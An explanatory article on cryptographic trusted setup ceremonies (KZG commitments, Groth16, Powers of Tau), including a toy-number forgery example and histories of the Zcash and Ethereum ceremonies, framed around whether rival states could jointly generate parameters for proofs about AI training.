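# Trusted setup ceremonies and whether rival states could jointly generate parameters for AI training proofs

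## What is a trusted setup, and what could someone do with its secret?

A trusted setup produces the public parameters of a cryptographic proof system, which are the published values people use to make and check proofs. Somebody picks a random secret number, computes the parameters from it, and is then supposed to destroy the secret. This setup secret is also called a "trapdoor" or "toxic waste". Anyone who keeps a copy can make proofs of false statements that everyone else will accept. A ceremony is a trusted setup that several contributors carry out together, each mixing in their own secret, so that no single contributor holds the whole number.

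Most ceremonies so far have served blockchains, where a forged proof can create counterfeit money. The same mathematics could support an agreement on AI between two states that distrust each other. Each state might want to prove that its developers trained their models within agreed limits without handing over the models or training data for inspection. If the proofs depended on a setup secret, a state that held the secret could break the agreement and forge proofs of compliance. Neither state would therefore have reason to accept parameters that the other computed alone.

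### A proof about a hidden computation

Suppose a developer wants to prove that it followed a rule when training a model, such as a limit of one million training steps. The developer is the prover, and the party that checks the proof, such as a foreign government, is the verifier. In an agreement between two states, each would play both roles in turn. The developer could let the verifier repeat the training run, but that would mean handing over its data and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model), which it does not want to do.

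The developer first publishes one commitment to the data and another to the weights. A commitment is a short value that ties its maker to a particular message without revealing the message. *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg) calls these two properties binding and hiding. The developer then produces a proof of training, which shows roughly that there are a data set and a set of weights that match the published commitments, and that the agreed training procedure, run on that data, produces those weights. *Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues) gives a similar example, in which a server applies a machine-learning algorithm to a private genetic database and must convince a client that the answer came from the database the server committed to.

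The verifier needs soundness, which means a prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The prover needs zero knowledge, so that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

Many proof systems let a verifier check a training run quickly by translating the computation into polynomials, expressions such as X² + 1. Training is a long series of arithmetic steps, and a prover can always find a polynomial whose values at X = 0, 1, 2 and so on are the numbers that occurred in those steps. The training rule then becomes a set of equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so if the prover broke the rule anywhere, the equations will almost certainly fail when the verifier tests them at a random point. For this test to work, the prover must fix its polynomials before it learns the point and report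 their values there truthfully, and a polynomial commitment enforces both.

### Hiding a number in a curve point

The most important commitment scheme here requires numbers that people can calculate with but cannot read, and elliptic curves provide them. For this purpose, an elliptic curve is a huge set of points with a rule for adding any two to get another. Adding together x copies of an agreed point G gives the point xG, which cryptographers write as [x].

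Computing [x] from x is fast, even when x has dozens of digits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover x from [x]. Aleo, a blockchain project, illustrates this with a point R that somebody claims is 27P. Checking the claim is easy, but a person who has only P and R has no easy way to find the 27. Real systems use much larger numbers, up to roughly 2²⁵⁶. The numbers wrap around at a large prime, as hours do at twelve, and because the limit is prime, they can be divided as well as added and multiplied.

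Some arithmetic still works on hidden numbers. Adding [a] and [b] gives [a + b], and anyone can multiply a hidden number by a known one, for example by adding five copies of [a] to get [5a]. But nobody can compute [ab] from [a] and [b]. An operation called a pairing partly fills this gap. It takes two points, strictly speaking from two different groups, and returns a value that depends only on the product of the hidden numbers. That value is in a third group, so it can't be paired again to multiply by another hidden number. Pairings can still be used to check a product. Pairing [a] with [b] gives the same value as pairing [c] with [1] exactly when ab = c, and anyone can compare the two values without learning a, b or c.

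### The KZG commitment

The scheme that Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published in 2010 now carries their initials. Its public parameters are the points

[1], [tau], [tau²], [tau³], …

up to the highest power that any polynomial will need. Tau is the setup secret, and ceremonies that produce such lists take the name Powers of Tau from it. Kate and colleagues leave the choice of tau to "a (possibly distributed) trusted authority" and note that no later step of the scheme requires it.

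To commit to p(X) = X² + 1, a prover adds the published points [tau²] and [1]. The sum is [tau² + 1], which is [p(tau)]. Feist (2020) explains that this lets anyone evaluate a polynomial at a secret point that nobody knows, although the result is a curve point rather than a readable number. That single curve point is the commitment, and on one widely used curve it takes up 48 bytes, whatever the size of the polynomial.

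A prover who wanted to switch polynomials later would have to find, without knowing tau, a second polynomial that agrees with the first at tau. The largest setups in existence when Feist wrote had about 2²⁸ powers. He calculates that at that size, even a substitute that agrees with the original at as many points as possible would match it at tau with a probability of about 2 in 10⁶⁹.

Opening the commitment means proving its value at one chosen point. The verifier names a number z, and the prover replies with y and has to show that p(z) = y. Here a fact from school algebra helps: X − z divides p(X) − y without remainder exactly when p(z) = y. An honest prover carries out the division, gets a quotient q(X), and sends the point [q(tau)], which Kate and colleagues call the witness. The verifier then checks that

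p(tau) − y = q(tau) × (tau − z).

The verifier has hidden versions of all the values it needs. It subtracts [y] from the commitment and [z] from the published [tau], then uses the pairing to do the multiplication on the right-hand side.

If the prover tries to report a wrong value instead, the division leaves a remainder, so no suitable quotient exists. The prover could look directly for a point that passes the check, but finding it would require dividing by tau − z, and the prover does not know tau. Cryptographers assume, but have not proved, that nobody can get around this. They call this the strong Diffie-Hellman assumption. Seurin's *Polynomial Commitment Schemes* proves that any method of opening one commitment to two different values at the same point would also break the assumption.

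### A forgery in small numbers

This example keeps only the remainder after dividing each number by 101, and it sets tau to 35. All the values are visible here, but in a real system tau, the committed value and the witness would appear only as curve points. The values z and y would still be readable.

Suppose tau is 35 and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The prover commits to p(X) = X² + 1. Since 35² + 1 = 1226, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 101, the commitment hides 14. The verifier asks for the value at z = 2, and the true answer is 5. Dividing X² + 1 − 5 by X − 2 gives X + 2, which is 37 at tau, so the honest witness is 37. The verifier checks that the witness times tau − z equals the committed value minus the answer. The first is 37 × 33 = 1221, which leaves a remainder of 9, and the second is 14 − 5 = 9, so the verifier accepts.

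Suppose someone who knows that tau is 35 claims that p(2) = 50. The left side of the check becomes 14 − 50 = −36, which is 65 modulo 101. The forger needs a witness that gives 65 when multiplied by 33, and ordinary division modulo 101 yields 54. This witness passes because 54 × 33 = 1782, which leaves a remainder of 65 when divided by 101.

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed value of p(2) | 5 | 50 |
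| Witness | 37 | 54 |
| Committed value minus claim | 14 − 5 = 9 | 14 − 50 = 65 |
| Witness × (tau − z) | 37 × 33 = 9 | 54 × 33 = 65 |
| Verifier's decision | accept | accept |

The forger did not use the polynomial X² + 1 or need to know the value 14. Dividing by 33 modulo 101 is the same as multiplying by 49, because 33 × 49 = 1617, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. A real forger would therefore take the commitment as a curve point, subtract [50] and multiply the result by 49. This makes the attack so general that, as Seurin writes, anyone who knows the secret can open any commitment at any point to any value.

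Someone who knows the secret, tau, can forge a proof of training. The verifier checks the training rule at a random point, and the forger opens its commitments to whatever values make the equations balance. The proof then passes even if the training run broke the rule or never happened. Wang, Cohney and Bonneau conclude in *SoK*, a survey of trusted setups, that knowledge of tau destroys the binding property and with it the soundness of every proof system that relies on KZG commitments.

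The secret is much less useful for spying, at least when the parameters have the correct form. Kate and colleagues point out that p(tau) is only one more value of the polynomial. If the polynomial is random and its owner has opened it at fewer points than its degree, that extra value is not enough to work out the rest.

### Why the forgery leaves no trace

An investigator could not later tell from the opening alone that the witness 54 was fake, because an honest prover could have produced the same opening from a different polynomial, 54X + 43. This polynomial's value is 14 at 35 and 50 at 2 (both modulo 101), so an honest prover who had committed to it would have published the same commitment, given the same answer and computed the same witness. No statistical test can distinguish the two openings, because only one witness passes the check for a given commitment, point and claimed value,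 and an honest prover and a forger both have to send it.

If a forger opened the same commitment at 2 to both 5 and 50, the contradiction would show everyone that the binding had failed. A careful forger would publish only the false opening, so the proof alone would not reveal the forgery. Other evidence, such as an informant inside the developer, might show that a statement was false, but it would not show whether the cause was a leaked secret or a fault in the software.

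Complete proof systems have the same weakness, which follows from the definition of zero knowledge. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) presents the system now known as Groth16, whose proofs consist of three curve points. Its setup produces the public parameters and a "simulation trapdoor". A procedure called the simulator can use this trapdoor to make a proof of a given statement without the prover's private data. For true statements, the simulated proofs have exactly the same distribution as real ones. Cryptographers use this fact to show that a real proof reveals none of the private data, since someone who never saw the data could have produced it. In normal use nobody has the trapdoor, so nobody can run the simulator. But anyone who kept the trapdoor could use it to forge proofs, because, as Wang and colleagues note, a simulator can also output valid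 proofs of false statements.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues warned in 2015 that an attacker who had compromised soundness might do significant damage without being detected. Bottinelli (2020) notes in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* that a holder of the secret could counterfeit a currency that relies on such proofs without anyone noticing. A state worried about its rival's compliance would be worse off than a currency's users in one respect. It could not wait for signs of abuse before withdrawing its trust, because the proofs would look equally valid before and after the secret leaked.

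The person who ran the setup also cannot show afterwards that the secret is gone. Anyone can copy digital data, and Wang and colleagues observe that there is generally no cryptographic proof of deletion. Feist imagines generating tau on a computer with no network connection and then burning it. Everyone would still have to trust that the operator had not built in a hidden channel.

### Parameters without a secret

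Transparent proof systems avoid the problem by deriving their parameters from public randomness. Wang and colleagues give the example of two points that anyone can compute by putting a public constant through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. Some number relates the two points, but nobody has ever known it, so there is nothing to delete. KZG parameters cannot be generated this way, because computing [s²] from a random point [s] requires knowing s. Transparent systems generally have longer proofs or slower verification, and many blockchain projects have accepted the risk of a setup secret to get proofs that are short and quick to check.

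## How does a ceremony keep the secret from everyone?

Contributors to a ceremony take turns changing the public parameters, and each supplies one factor of tau. Because they work only on curve points, they never see tau itself.

### Powers of Tau, one contribution at a time

The list of powers starts with tau = 1. Every entry is then the point [1], and nothing about it is secret. Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Lite-PoT*, compare this starting list to a first contribution whose secret everyone knows. A coordinator then passes the list from one contributor to the next. Contributors cannot work side by side, because each needs the previous one's result. Each contributor does the following:

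1. Receive the current list [tau], [tau²], [tau³] and so on.
2. Draw a random secret r, which must not be zero.
3. Multiply the first point by r, the second by r², the third by r³, and so on to the end of the list.
4. Publish the new list with a proof of knowing r.
5. Delete r.

After the third step, the second entry hides r² × tau², which equals (r × tau)². The other entries follow the same pattern, so the result is again a list of powers, now of the secret r × tau.

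Two contributors could have made the tau of 35 from the forgery example if the first drew 7 and the second drew 5, again keeping only remainders modulo 101. The first contributor's two entries would hide 7 and 7², which is 49. The second contributor would multiply the first entry by 5 and the second by 25, so the entries would then hide 35 and the remainder of 49 × 25. That product is 1225, which equals 35² and leaves a remainder of 13.

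| | Number hidden in [tau] | Number hidden in [tau²] |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After the first contributor (secret 7) | 7 | 49 |
| After the second contributor (secret 5) | 35 | 13 |

The first contributor knows the 7 and can see the final point [35], but to learn the 35 they would have to recover a number from a curve point. The second contributor, who knows the 5, has the same problem. In this small example either of them could try all 100 possibilities, but with numbers of real size there are far too many to try. If the two shared their numbers, they could multiply 7 by 5 and forge any proof they liked.

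Tau is the product of the contributors' secrets, so secrets of 7 and 5 give 35. Some popular guides wrongly claim that the secrets are added. A contributor could in principle add a secret r to tau, because (tau + r)² = tau² + 2r × tau + r², but each new entry would then depend on all the earlier ones, and every contribution would take much longer. Contributors are banned from using r = 0, because multiplying by it would turn every hidden number into 0, and everyone would know tau.

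### Checking that nobody cheats

The second contributor could discard the list they received and start again with their own tau. If they chose 11, they would publish [11] and [20], because 11² = 121 leaves a remainder of 20. The list would be a valid list of powers, but the second contributor alone would know its secret.

The proof of knowledge prevents the swap by making the contributor show that they know the number r that turns the previous first point into the new one. Going from 7 to 11 takes r = 16, because 7 × 16 = 112, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 101. The only way to find 16 is to divide 11 by 7, and the cheat doesn't know the 7.

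Ng and colleagues describe an earlier ceremony design, by Nikolaenko and colleagues, in which contributors use Schnorr's protocol to prove they know their secrets. An honest second contributor whose secret is 5 would pick a throwaway random number, say 20, and publish the sum of 20 copies of the previous point [7], which is [39]. A hash of the published values gives an unpredictable challenge, say 4, and the contributor answers with 20 + 4 × 5 = 40. The verifier checks that 40 copies of [7] add up to the same point as [39] plus four copies of the new point [35], and both come to [78]. The answer 40 does not reveal the 5, because only the contributor knows the 20. Someone who did not know the 5 could give a correct answer only by guessing the challenge in advance.

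Ceremonies for Groth16 use a pairing to check that the new list extends the old one. Each contributor also publishes their secret as a curve point, here [5], as Bingol specifies in *Multi-party Setup Ceremony for Generating Tokamak zk-SNARK Parameters*. The verifier then checks that pairing [7] with [5] gives the same value as pairing [35] with [1].

A contributor might know r and still put rubbish in the higher entries. To catch this, the verifier tests whether each entry equals the one before it times tau:

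pairing of [tauⁱ] with [1] = pairing of [tauⁱ⁻¹] with [tau].

In the example, pairing [13] with [1] must match pairing [35] with [35], and it does, because 35 × 35 leaves a remainder of 13. If the second contributor had multiplied both entries by 5, the second entry would hide the remainder of 49 × 5 = 245, which is 43, and the test would fail. A last check makes sure that the first entry does not hide zero.

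### Why one honest contributor is enough

Suppose every contributor except one joins a conspiracy. The conspirators can multiply their secrets to get a number k, but they don't know the honest contributor's secret r, and tau is k × r. Because the modulus is prime, multiplying by k only shuffles the possible values of r, so every non-zero value of tau stays equally likely. If the second contributor in the example cheats, knowing the 5 still leaves them 100 candidates for tau.

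The conspirators can also see the published points, and those points determine tau. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to recover a number from a curve point, and a security proof has to show that none of the extra material a ceremony publishes makes this easier.

*Snarky Ceremonies* (Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, 2021) gives such a proof for Groth16. It shows that an attacker who takes part in the ceremony cannot get an honest verifier to accept a proof unless the attacker knows private data that make the statement true, the parameters fail the ceremony's checks, or a phase of the ceremony had no honest contribution. Groth16 has two phases, and each needs an honest contributor, although the same person can serve in both. The popular version of the result, that one honest participant is enough, leaves this out. An honest contributor draws a truly random secret, follows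 the protocol and never lets the secret out. The prover's privacy does not depend on honest contributors, as long as the parameters pass the checks.

The argument turns a successful forger into a tool for solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The problem is to find a number z when given only [z], [z²], [z³] and so on up to some power, and the belief that nobody can do it goes by the name of the q-discrete logarithm assumption. Roughly, the proof runs like this:

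- Build z into the honest contributor's update, and let the attacker play all the other contributors.
- Recover the attacker's secrets from their proofs of knowledge, which shows how the final parameters depend on z.
- Wait for the attacker to produce an accepted proof of some statement, and write the verifier's equation as a polynomial in z.
- If that polynomial is zero everywhere, its coefficients contain the private data that make the statement true, so the attacker has not forged anything.
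- Otherwise z is one of the polynomial's roots, and a computer can find those quickly, which solves the supposedly infeasible problem.

Writing down the polynomial requires knowing how the attacker made the points in the proof. Kohlweiss and colleagues therefore work in the algebraic group model, which assumes that an attacker can make new curve points only by adding up multiples of points they have already seen, and must reveal the multiples. They also use the random oracle model, which assumes that the hash function behaves like a table of random values. A real attacker may not be bound by either assumption. Bingol defends the algebraic group model on the grounds that no weaker idealisation is known to be enough for a security proof of Groth16.

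The theorem also assumes good randomness. In a 2020 review for NCC Group, Bottinelli warns that a faulty random number generator could make the whole ceremony worthless even if every contributor were honest. A hundred contributors who all run the same faulty program may give no more protection than one. He recommends that contributors use independently written software, in different programming languages if possible, or at least different kinds of computer.

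### Nobody can prove a deletion

Like a single operator, contributors cannot prove that they deleted their secrets, because they could have copied them first. Wang and colleagues mention that quantum computation could in theory produce proofs of deletion under special conditions. They also consider using a secure hardware enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip that is supposed to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. Researchers have broken such enclaves.

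Even an honest contributor can fail to delete the secret. Bottinelli explains that when a program finishes with a variable, its value usually stays in memory until something else overwrites it. A programmer can add a command to wipe the memory, but the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, sometimes removes this command because the program never uses the variable again. Some programming languages offer functions that avoid this problem.

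A ceremony does not solve this problem, but it changes whose deletion matters. A contributor who has wiped their own secret can rely on the parameters without proof from anyone else, even if all the others kept theirs. People who did not contribute still have to believe that at least one contributor was honest. Wang and colleagues point out that the protection is also permanent. Once a single share is gone, an attacker gains nothing by corrupting or hacking its former owner. To steal tau, the attacker would have to reach each contributor before that contributor deleted their share.

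### Groth16 needs a second phase

A KZG commitment needs only the list of powers, so one ceremony can serve every statement up to a certain size. Groth16 also needs parameters that depend on the statement, so its ceremony has two phases. Phase 1 is Powers of Tau with two additional secrets, alpha and beta. Phase 2 produces the statement-specific parameters, so the contributors must repeat it for each statement.

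In Groth16, the polynomials that express a statement come in groups of three called u, v and w. For each private value in the computation, the parameters contain a point that hides

(beta × u(tau) + alpha × v(tau) + w(tau)) / delta,

where delta is one more secret. Phase 1 publishes the powers of tau, and also the powers multiplied by alpha and by beta. Anyone can combine these points to get the part above the line, just as a prover combines them to commit to a polynomial. Phase 2 carries out the division by delta.

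Dividing by delta keeps provers to the statement. The verifier's equation multiplies one point of the proof by delta, so a prover must build that point from parameters already divided by delta. Those parameters are available only in the combinations that belong to the statement. If delta were public, as it is when a project skips Phase 2 and leaves it at 1, a prover could also build the point from other combinations.

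The small example extends to Phase 2, with Bottinelli's polynomial 3X + 1 standing in for the expression above the line. At tau = 35 the polynomial equals 106, or 5 modulo 101. Anyone can compute [5] without knowing the 35, by adding three copies of [35] to [1]. Phase 2 starts with this hidden 5 and delta = 1. The first contributor draws 2, multiplies delta by 2 and divides the hidden 5 by 2, which gives 53, since 53 × 2 = 106. The second contributor draws 3, so delta becomes 6 and the 53 becomes 85, since 85 × 3 = 255, which leaves a remainder of 53. A verifier checks the result by pairing [85] with [6], which gives the same value as pairing [5] with [1], because 85 × 6 = 510 leaves a remainder of 5.

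A new statement has different polynomials and therefore different numerators. Somebody would have to divide these by delta too, but the contributors have deleted their shares of it, so they have to come together again and make a new delta.

For the same reason, Phase 1 must end before Phase 2 begins. To multiply tau by a further factor r during Phase 2, a contributor would have to turn a point hiding (3 × tau + 1) / delta into one hiding (3 × r × tau + 1) / delta. That requires changing only one part of the sum, and the contributor can't separate the two parts when they are combined in a single curve point.

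Most of the shared work is in Phase 1. When Bottinelli wrote, one turn could take several hours on a modern machine, with dozens of gigabytes to download and upload. But projects can reuse the result. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proposes a way for writers to prove that a person typed a text. The scheme would use an existing Powers of Tau transcript and hold only a Phase 2. Its proofs compare a writer's behaviour with population averages built into the equations, so even updating those averages would require a new Phase 2. According to the paper, organisations that expect to revise their statements often would do better with a proof system that needs only a universal setup, even though each proof then takes more work to check.

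Large projects may also need to prove several statements. The blockchain project Zkopru repeated Phase 2 for 16 of them. *Zkopru Trusted Setup Completed* (Privacy & Scaling Explorations, 2021) reports more than 5,100 contributions from 369 people over 22 days.

### From a closed group to an open queue

The early protocols required a fixed group of participants. In the protocol that Ben-Sasson and colleagues published in 2015, all participants first had to publish commitments to their secrets. This prevented anyone from choosing a secret after seeing what the others had done, but it also required everyone to stay to the end. Generating parameters for Zerocash, the academic design behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, took 3n + 3 rounds with n participants, and each participant's computer had to work for 14,124 seconds, or almost four hours. A participant who dropped out or cheated could stop the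 process and leave the others without parameters, although they would know who was responsible.

Bowe, Gabizon and Green adapted this protocol for Zcash's first ceremony and published their version in 2017. According to *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, by Zcash's developer, the Electric Coin Company, participants had to wait their turn in each of three rounds of computation. Throughout that time they held secrets that an attacker could steal, so they had to guard their computers. The company concluded that the method could not work for more than a handful of people.

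Later that year, Bowe, Gabizon and Miers removed the opening commitments in *Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model* (2017). Their protocol introduced the two-phase structure used today and lets contributors arrive, take their turn and leave. If someone fails to appear, the next person can go instead. A ceremony can stay open for months and accept as many people as want to take part.

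Without the opening commitments, however, the last contributor can influence the result. After seeing [7], they could try thousands of values for r and keep one that gives the final point some property they like, such as a string of zeros in its encoding. They would not learn tau this way, but tau would no longer be uniformly random, and the security proof of the time required it to be.

Bowe and colleagues solved this with a random beacon, a public source of random numbers whose output nobody can know before a certain time. After the last contribution, the coordinator waits for the beacon's value and multiplies it into the parameters like one more secret. If the beacon gave 3, the tau of 35 would become 105, or 4 modulo 101. For Sapling, a later Zcash ceremony, the organisers chose the number of a future Bitcoin block. When the block appeared, they put its hash through the hash function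 SHA-256 another 2⁴² times, or about 4.4 trillion. This makes manipulation harder for Bitcoin miners, who create the blocks, because they would have to finish the calculation before knowing whether a block suited them.

Bottinelli presents the beacon as a remedy for both this kind of influence and a last contributor who discards everyone else's work. The beacon alone can't stop such a contributor, because its value is public and so adds no secrecy. A cheat who had replaced the list with one based on 11 would multiply 11 by 3 to get the final secret. The proof of knowledge is what prevents the replacement.

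Groth, Kohlweiss and colleagues designed a proof system whose parameters never have to be final (*Updatable and Universal Common Reference Strings with Applications to zk-SNARKs*, 2018). Anyone can add a contribution at any time, and the system is sound if at least one contributor up to that point was honest. A verifier who trusts none of the earlier contributors can add their own secret, even years later, and rely on the updated parameters. Proofs made with the older parameters still depend on at least one earlier contributor having been honest. The same parameters work for any statement up to a fixed size.

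The first version was impractical because its parameters grew with the square of the statement's size, so a statement with a million steps would have needed about a trillion entries. *Sonic*, a 2019 proof system, reduced this to linear growth, and Marlin and PlonK made further savings. These systems were still less efficient than Groth16 when Kohlweiss and colleagues compared them in 2021, which is one reason projects kept holding two-phase ceremonies.

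Kohlweiss and colleagues then showed that these ceremonies do not need the beacon. This is useful because a trustworthy beacon is hard to find. Some designs need a complex setup ceremony, others need specialised hardware, and miners can influence block hashes. Without a beacon, a dishonest contributor can bias tau, but the researchers proved that this does not help the contributor forge anything. Roughly, someone who tries a million values of r can choose among a million random-looking lists, which helps only if about one list in a million is weak, and in that case ordinary lists would not be safe either.

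The new proof also covers ceremonies that did use a beacon, even a bad one, because it can treat the beacon as one more malicious contributor. The 2017 analysis had shown only that the proof of knowledge was secure by itself, but an attacker in a real ceremony also sees other people's proofs and many curve points whose hidden numbers the attacker doesn't know. Kohlweiss and colleagues changed the proof of knowledge slightly and showed that it is secure even against an attacker who sees all of this.

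### Who checks the transcript?

All these results depend on somebody running the checks. Anyone can do so, because the transcript contains every contribution and its proof, but it takes time. Bowe, Gabizon and Miers reported that checking a single update could take 55 minutes for a statement with 2²¹ (about two million) multiplications. At that rate, checking a ceremony with 100 contributions would take one computer almost four days. They wrote that "the verification is not run by individual users" but by the coordinator and anyone else who is interested.

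Baghery (2025) argues in *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* that this is not enough, and describes simple attacks that become possible unless either each user or all the contributors check the final parameters. In such an attack, a dishonest coordinator could wait until after the last contribution and then publish a list made from a secret of its own. The list would have the right structure, and proofs made with it would work normally. Users who downloaded it without comparing it with the transcript would not notice the change, and neither would an honest contributor who had left after their turn.

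If every contributor does the checks, the honest one among them will report any problem. Leaving the checks to a few contributors isn't safe, because nobody knows which contributor is honest and those few might be colluding. A user who checks everything personally doesn't need to rely on any contributor's report.

Batching makes the check much faster by combining many equations into one. Suppose the example list had a third entry, which would hide 35 × 13 = 455, or 51. The verifier would have to confirm that 35 times the first entry is the second and that 35 times the second is the third. It can check both with one pairing test by multiplying the second equation by a random number, say 10, and adding it to the first. Both sides of the combined equation then come to 18. If either original equation were wrong, the combined one would almost certainly be wrong too, because the errors could cancel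 only if the multiplier had a particular value, and the cheat could not predict the multiplier. With millions of entries, batching replaces millions of pairings with a few, though the verifier still has to multiply and add up all the points.

Baghery applies batching to the original Powers of Tau protocol and reports that it makes checking practical even for large ceremonies. If the combined test fails, a recursive search helps find the contributor responsible.

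A valid transcript still does not prove that the contributors were different people. One person could have made every contribution under a hundred names, and all the mathematical checks would pass. Contributors therefore often publish a hash of their contribution through an account that others can recognise. RISC Zero's *Trusted Setup Ceremony*, a guide from a company that makes proof software, explains how to check both the transcript and the published hashes. The public program snarkjs tests the transcript and lists the hash of every contribution, which readers can compare with the hashes that contributors posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the guide's run, snarkjs had to be allowed about 32 gigabytes of memory, which is more than many home computers have.

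### What the coordinator can do

The coordinator holds no secret, and anyone can repeat its calculations from the transcript. It could still exclude an unwelcome contributor by refusing their contribution or keeping them waiting until the ceremony closed. If it admitted only its own allies, they would hold every share of tau, and the transcript would still be valid. It could also show a contributor a transcript that included their contribution and give users a different one.

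Wang and colleagues distinguish a setup protocol, which is a piece of mathematics, from a ceremony, which is a real event. A protocol's security proof often assumes a public notice board that everyone can read and write to. These problems arise because somebody, usually the coordinator, has to provide that board in a ceremony.

One alternative is a blockchain, where many computers keep identical copies of a record and follow the same rules for adding to it. Nikolaenko and colleagues use a smart contract, a program that all these computers run, to receive each contribution, check it and store the new list. Anyone can take part, and everyone sees the same result. The drawback is that users pay for every calculation. Ng and colleagues cite a cost of about $315 for one contribution to a list of only 1,024 powers.

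Ng and colleagues reduce the cost in two ways. First, their smart contract checks the proof of knowledge immediately but assumes that the rest of the list has the correct structure. If anyone later finds an error, they can submit a short proof, and the contract returns to the last valid list. This cuts computing fees to about a sixteenth and makes lists of up to 2¹⁵ (32,768) powers affordable. Second, contributors can send their updates to an operator, who combines them and passes on the result with a single short proof. The operator learns no secrets, and anyone who distrusts the existing operators can become one.

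This removes most of the coordinator's power, but somebody must now watch for badly formed lists and report them in time. Participants also have to trust the blockchain to keep running and to let everyone take part. Size is another limitation, since the largest setups Feist knew of in 2020 had about 8,000 times as many powers.

*Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (Hassan and Rouhani, 2026) describes a ceremony in which a group of computers that already process transactions for a blockchain share the coordinator's job. These computers take turns contributing. After each turn the others check the new list, and it counts only if a large majority approves. The group drops any member that cheats or fails to answer, and continues without restarting. In tests, ceremonies with 6 participants took 47 to 99 seconds on average, and those with 12 took 113 to 275 seconds,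 even though some participants deliberately disconnected or sent invalid lists. However, the lists were very small and all the participants were programs on one machine, so the results show that the recovery procedure works but not how long a large ceremony would take.

It is unclear whether participants ever reveal their secrets. To stop the last contributor from influencing the result, participants publish a hash of their secret at the start, and according to the paper they later reveal the values so that others can check them. But the paper also states that each participant deletes the secret immediately and never shows it to anyone. These statements cannot both be true of the same number, and if all the participants revealed their secrets, anyone could calculate tau.

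Hassan and Rouhani also want the group to generate completely new parameters at regular intervals, so that a compromised ceremony does harm only until the next one. Proofs accepted in the meantime would remain doubtful. Unlike updating the old parameters, starting afresh also throws away every earlier contribution. Updated parameters are safe if anyone who ever contributed was honest, but the safety of a new set depends entirely on the few participants in its own round.

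## How were the Zcash and Ethereum ceremonies run?

Much of the practical experience with ceremonies comes from two blockchains, Zcash and Ethereum. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide a payment's sender, recipient and amount, held its first ceremony in 2016 to generate parameters for its payment proofs. Engineers who built on Zcash's work later began a ceremony that is still open and whose results any project can use. Then, in 2023, Ethereum, which runs programs as well as processing payments, collected far more contributions than Zcash's first ceremony had.

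| Ceremony | Dates | Contributions | What the parameters cover | How people joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash's first | October 2016 | 6 | One fixed statement about Zcash payments | By invitation |
| Zcash's Powers of Tau | November 2017 to April 2018 | 87 | Statements of up to 2²¹ (about 2 million) multiplications | Through a mailing list or by writing to the coordinator |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau | Since 2019 | Still growing | Statements of up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) constraints, roughly one per multiplication | By taking a turn that the coordinator schedules |
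| Ethereum's KZG ceremony | 13 January to 8 August 2023 | 141,416 | Four lists of 2¹² to 2¹⁵ (4,096 to 32,768) powers | By signing in with an Ethereum address or a GitHub account |

Ethereum's ceremony could accept many contributors because its parameters were small. Contributing took less than a minute once a person's turn came, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the KZG Ceremony* (2022). The Perpetual Powers of Tau has about 16,000 times as many powers as Ethereum's longest list, and a turn in a ceremony of that size can take hours. An agreement that needed parameters for very large computations might get dozens of contributors, but is unlikely to get a hundred thousand.

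### Six people and one disc

The 2016 protocol required the organisers to fix the participants in advance. Pruden and Matlala, in a history of ceremonies for the standards group ZKProof, note that this limited participation to experts whom others could trust to do it properly. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, was one of the six. Zooko Wilcox, who led the company behind Zcash, invited him in an unencrypted Twitter message. Todd asked to move to an encrypted app, because an invitation alone could make someone a target. They settled on the weekend of 22 and 23 October.

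Each participant used two computers. One exchanged data with the other participants over the internet. The second, the compute node, held the secret and was air-gapped, meaning it never went online. The participant carried data between the two machines on discs.

Participants bought new hardware with cash from a randomly chosen shop, on the theory that no attacker could tamper with the stock of every shop. Todd turned down a suggestion to work with another participant who had already bought his machines, because a second witness would add nothing if those machines contained a back door. He then drove through British Columbia with his computers in a rented car, so that any attack would have to come from something inside the car. He asked Wilcox what the budget was but kept his plan to himself.

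However, all six compute nodes started from copies of the same DVD, which held a complete Linux operating system and the ceremony program. If somebody had planted a fault in that software, all six secrets could have leaked, however well each person guarded the hardware. Todd had raised this with Wilcox before the ceremony, and he wrote in his account that he knew of no independent check of how the company had built the disc. Until somebody did one, he considered the ceremony "a bunch of crypto hocus pocus that means nothing".

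Such a check relies on a deterministic build, which means that anyone who runs the published source code through the same tools should get the same file, bit for bit, and can compare it with the one on the disc. Todd later took his account down, explaining in a notice at the top that he was waiting for answers about the deterministic builds and no longer believed the ceremony should be called a multi-party computation.

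Todd was harsher later, in a talk about the ceremony titled *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*. He said the build instructions started from hundreds of megabytes of ready-made Linux programs that nobody could realistically examine. They also called for the latest stable version of a compiler rather than a specific one, so anyone who repeated the build after an update would get a different result. The compiler used in the ceremony was one day old. Todd apologised for telling a good story about his drive when it rested on software that nobody had verified.

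He welcomed the wider participation in Zcash's next ceremony but still described such events as security theatre. He said he might now prefer a setup by one person who openly asks to be trusted. That would not work for a party that trusts nobody else, whereas a ceremony lets such a party contribute a secret using equipment and software it has checked itself.

### Opening the door to volunteers

Zcash announced its Powers of Tau ceremony in November 2017. *Conclusion of the Powers of Tau Ceremony* (Bowe and Davies, 2018) reported its end the following April. Bowe, an employee of the Zcash Company, and Davies, a member of the community, coordinated it one after the other. They encouraged contributors to publish attestations, written accounts of what each had done. They also released the transcript, the final parameters and a tool for checking both, and placed a copy of the transcript in the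 Internet Archive.

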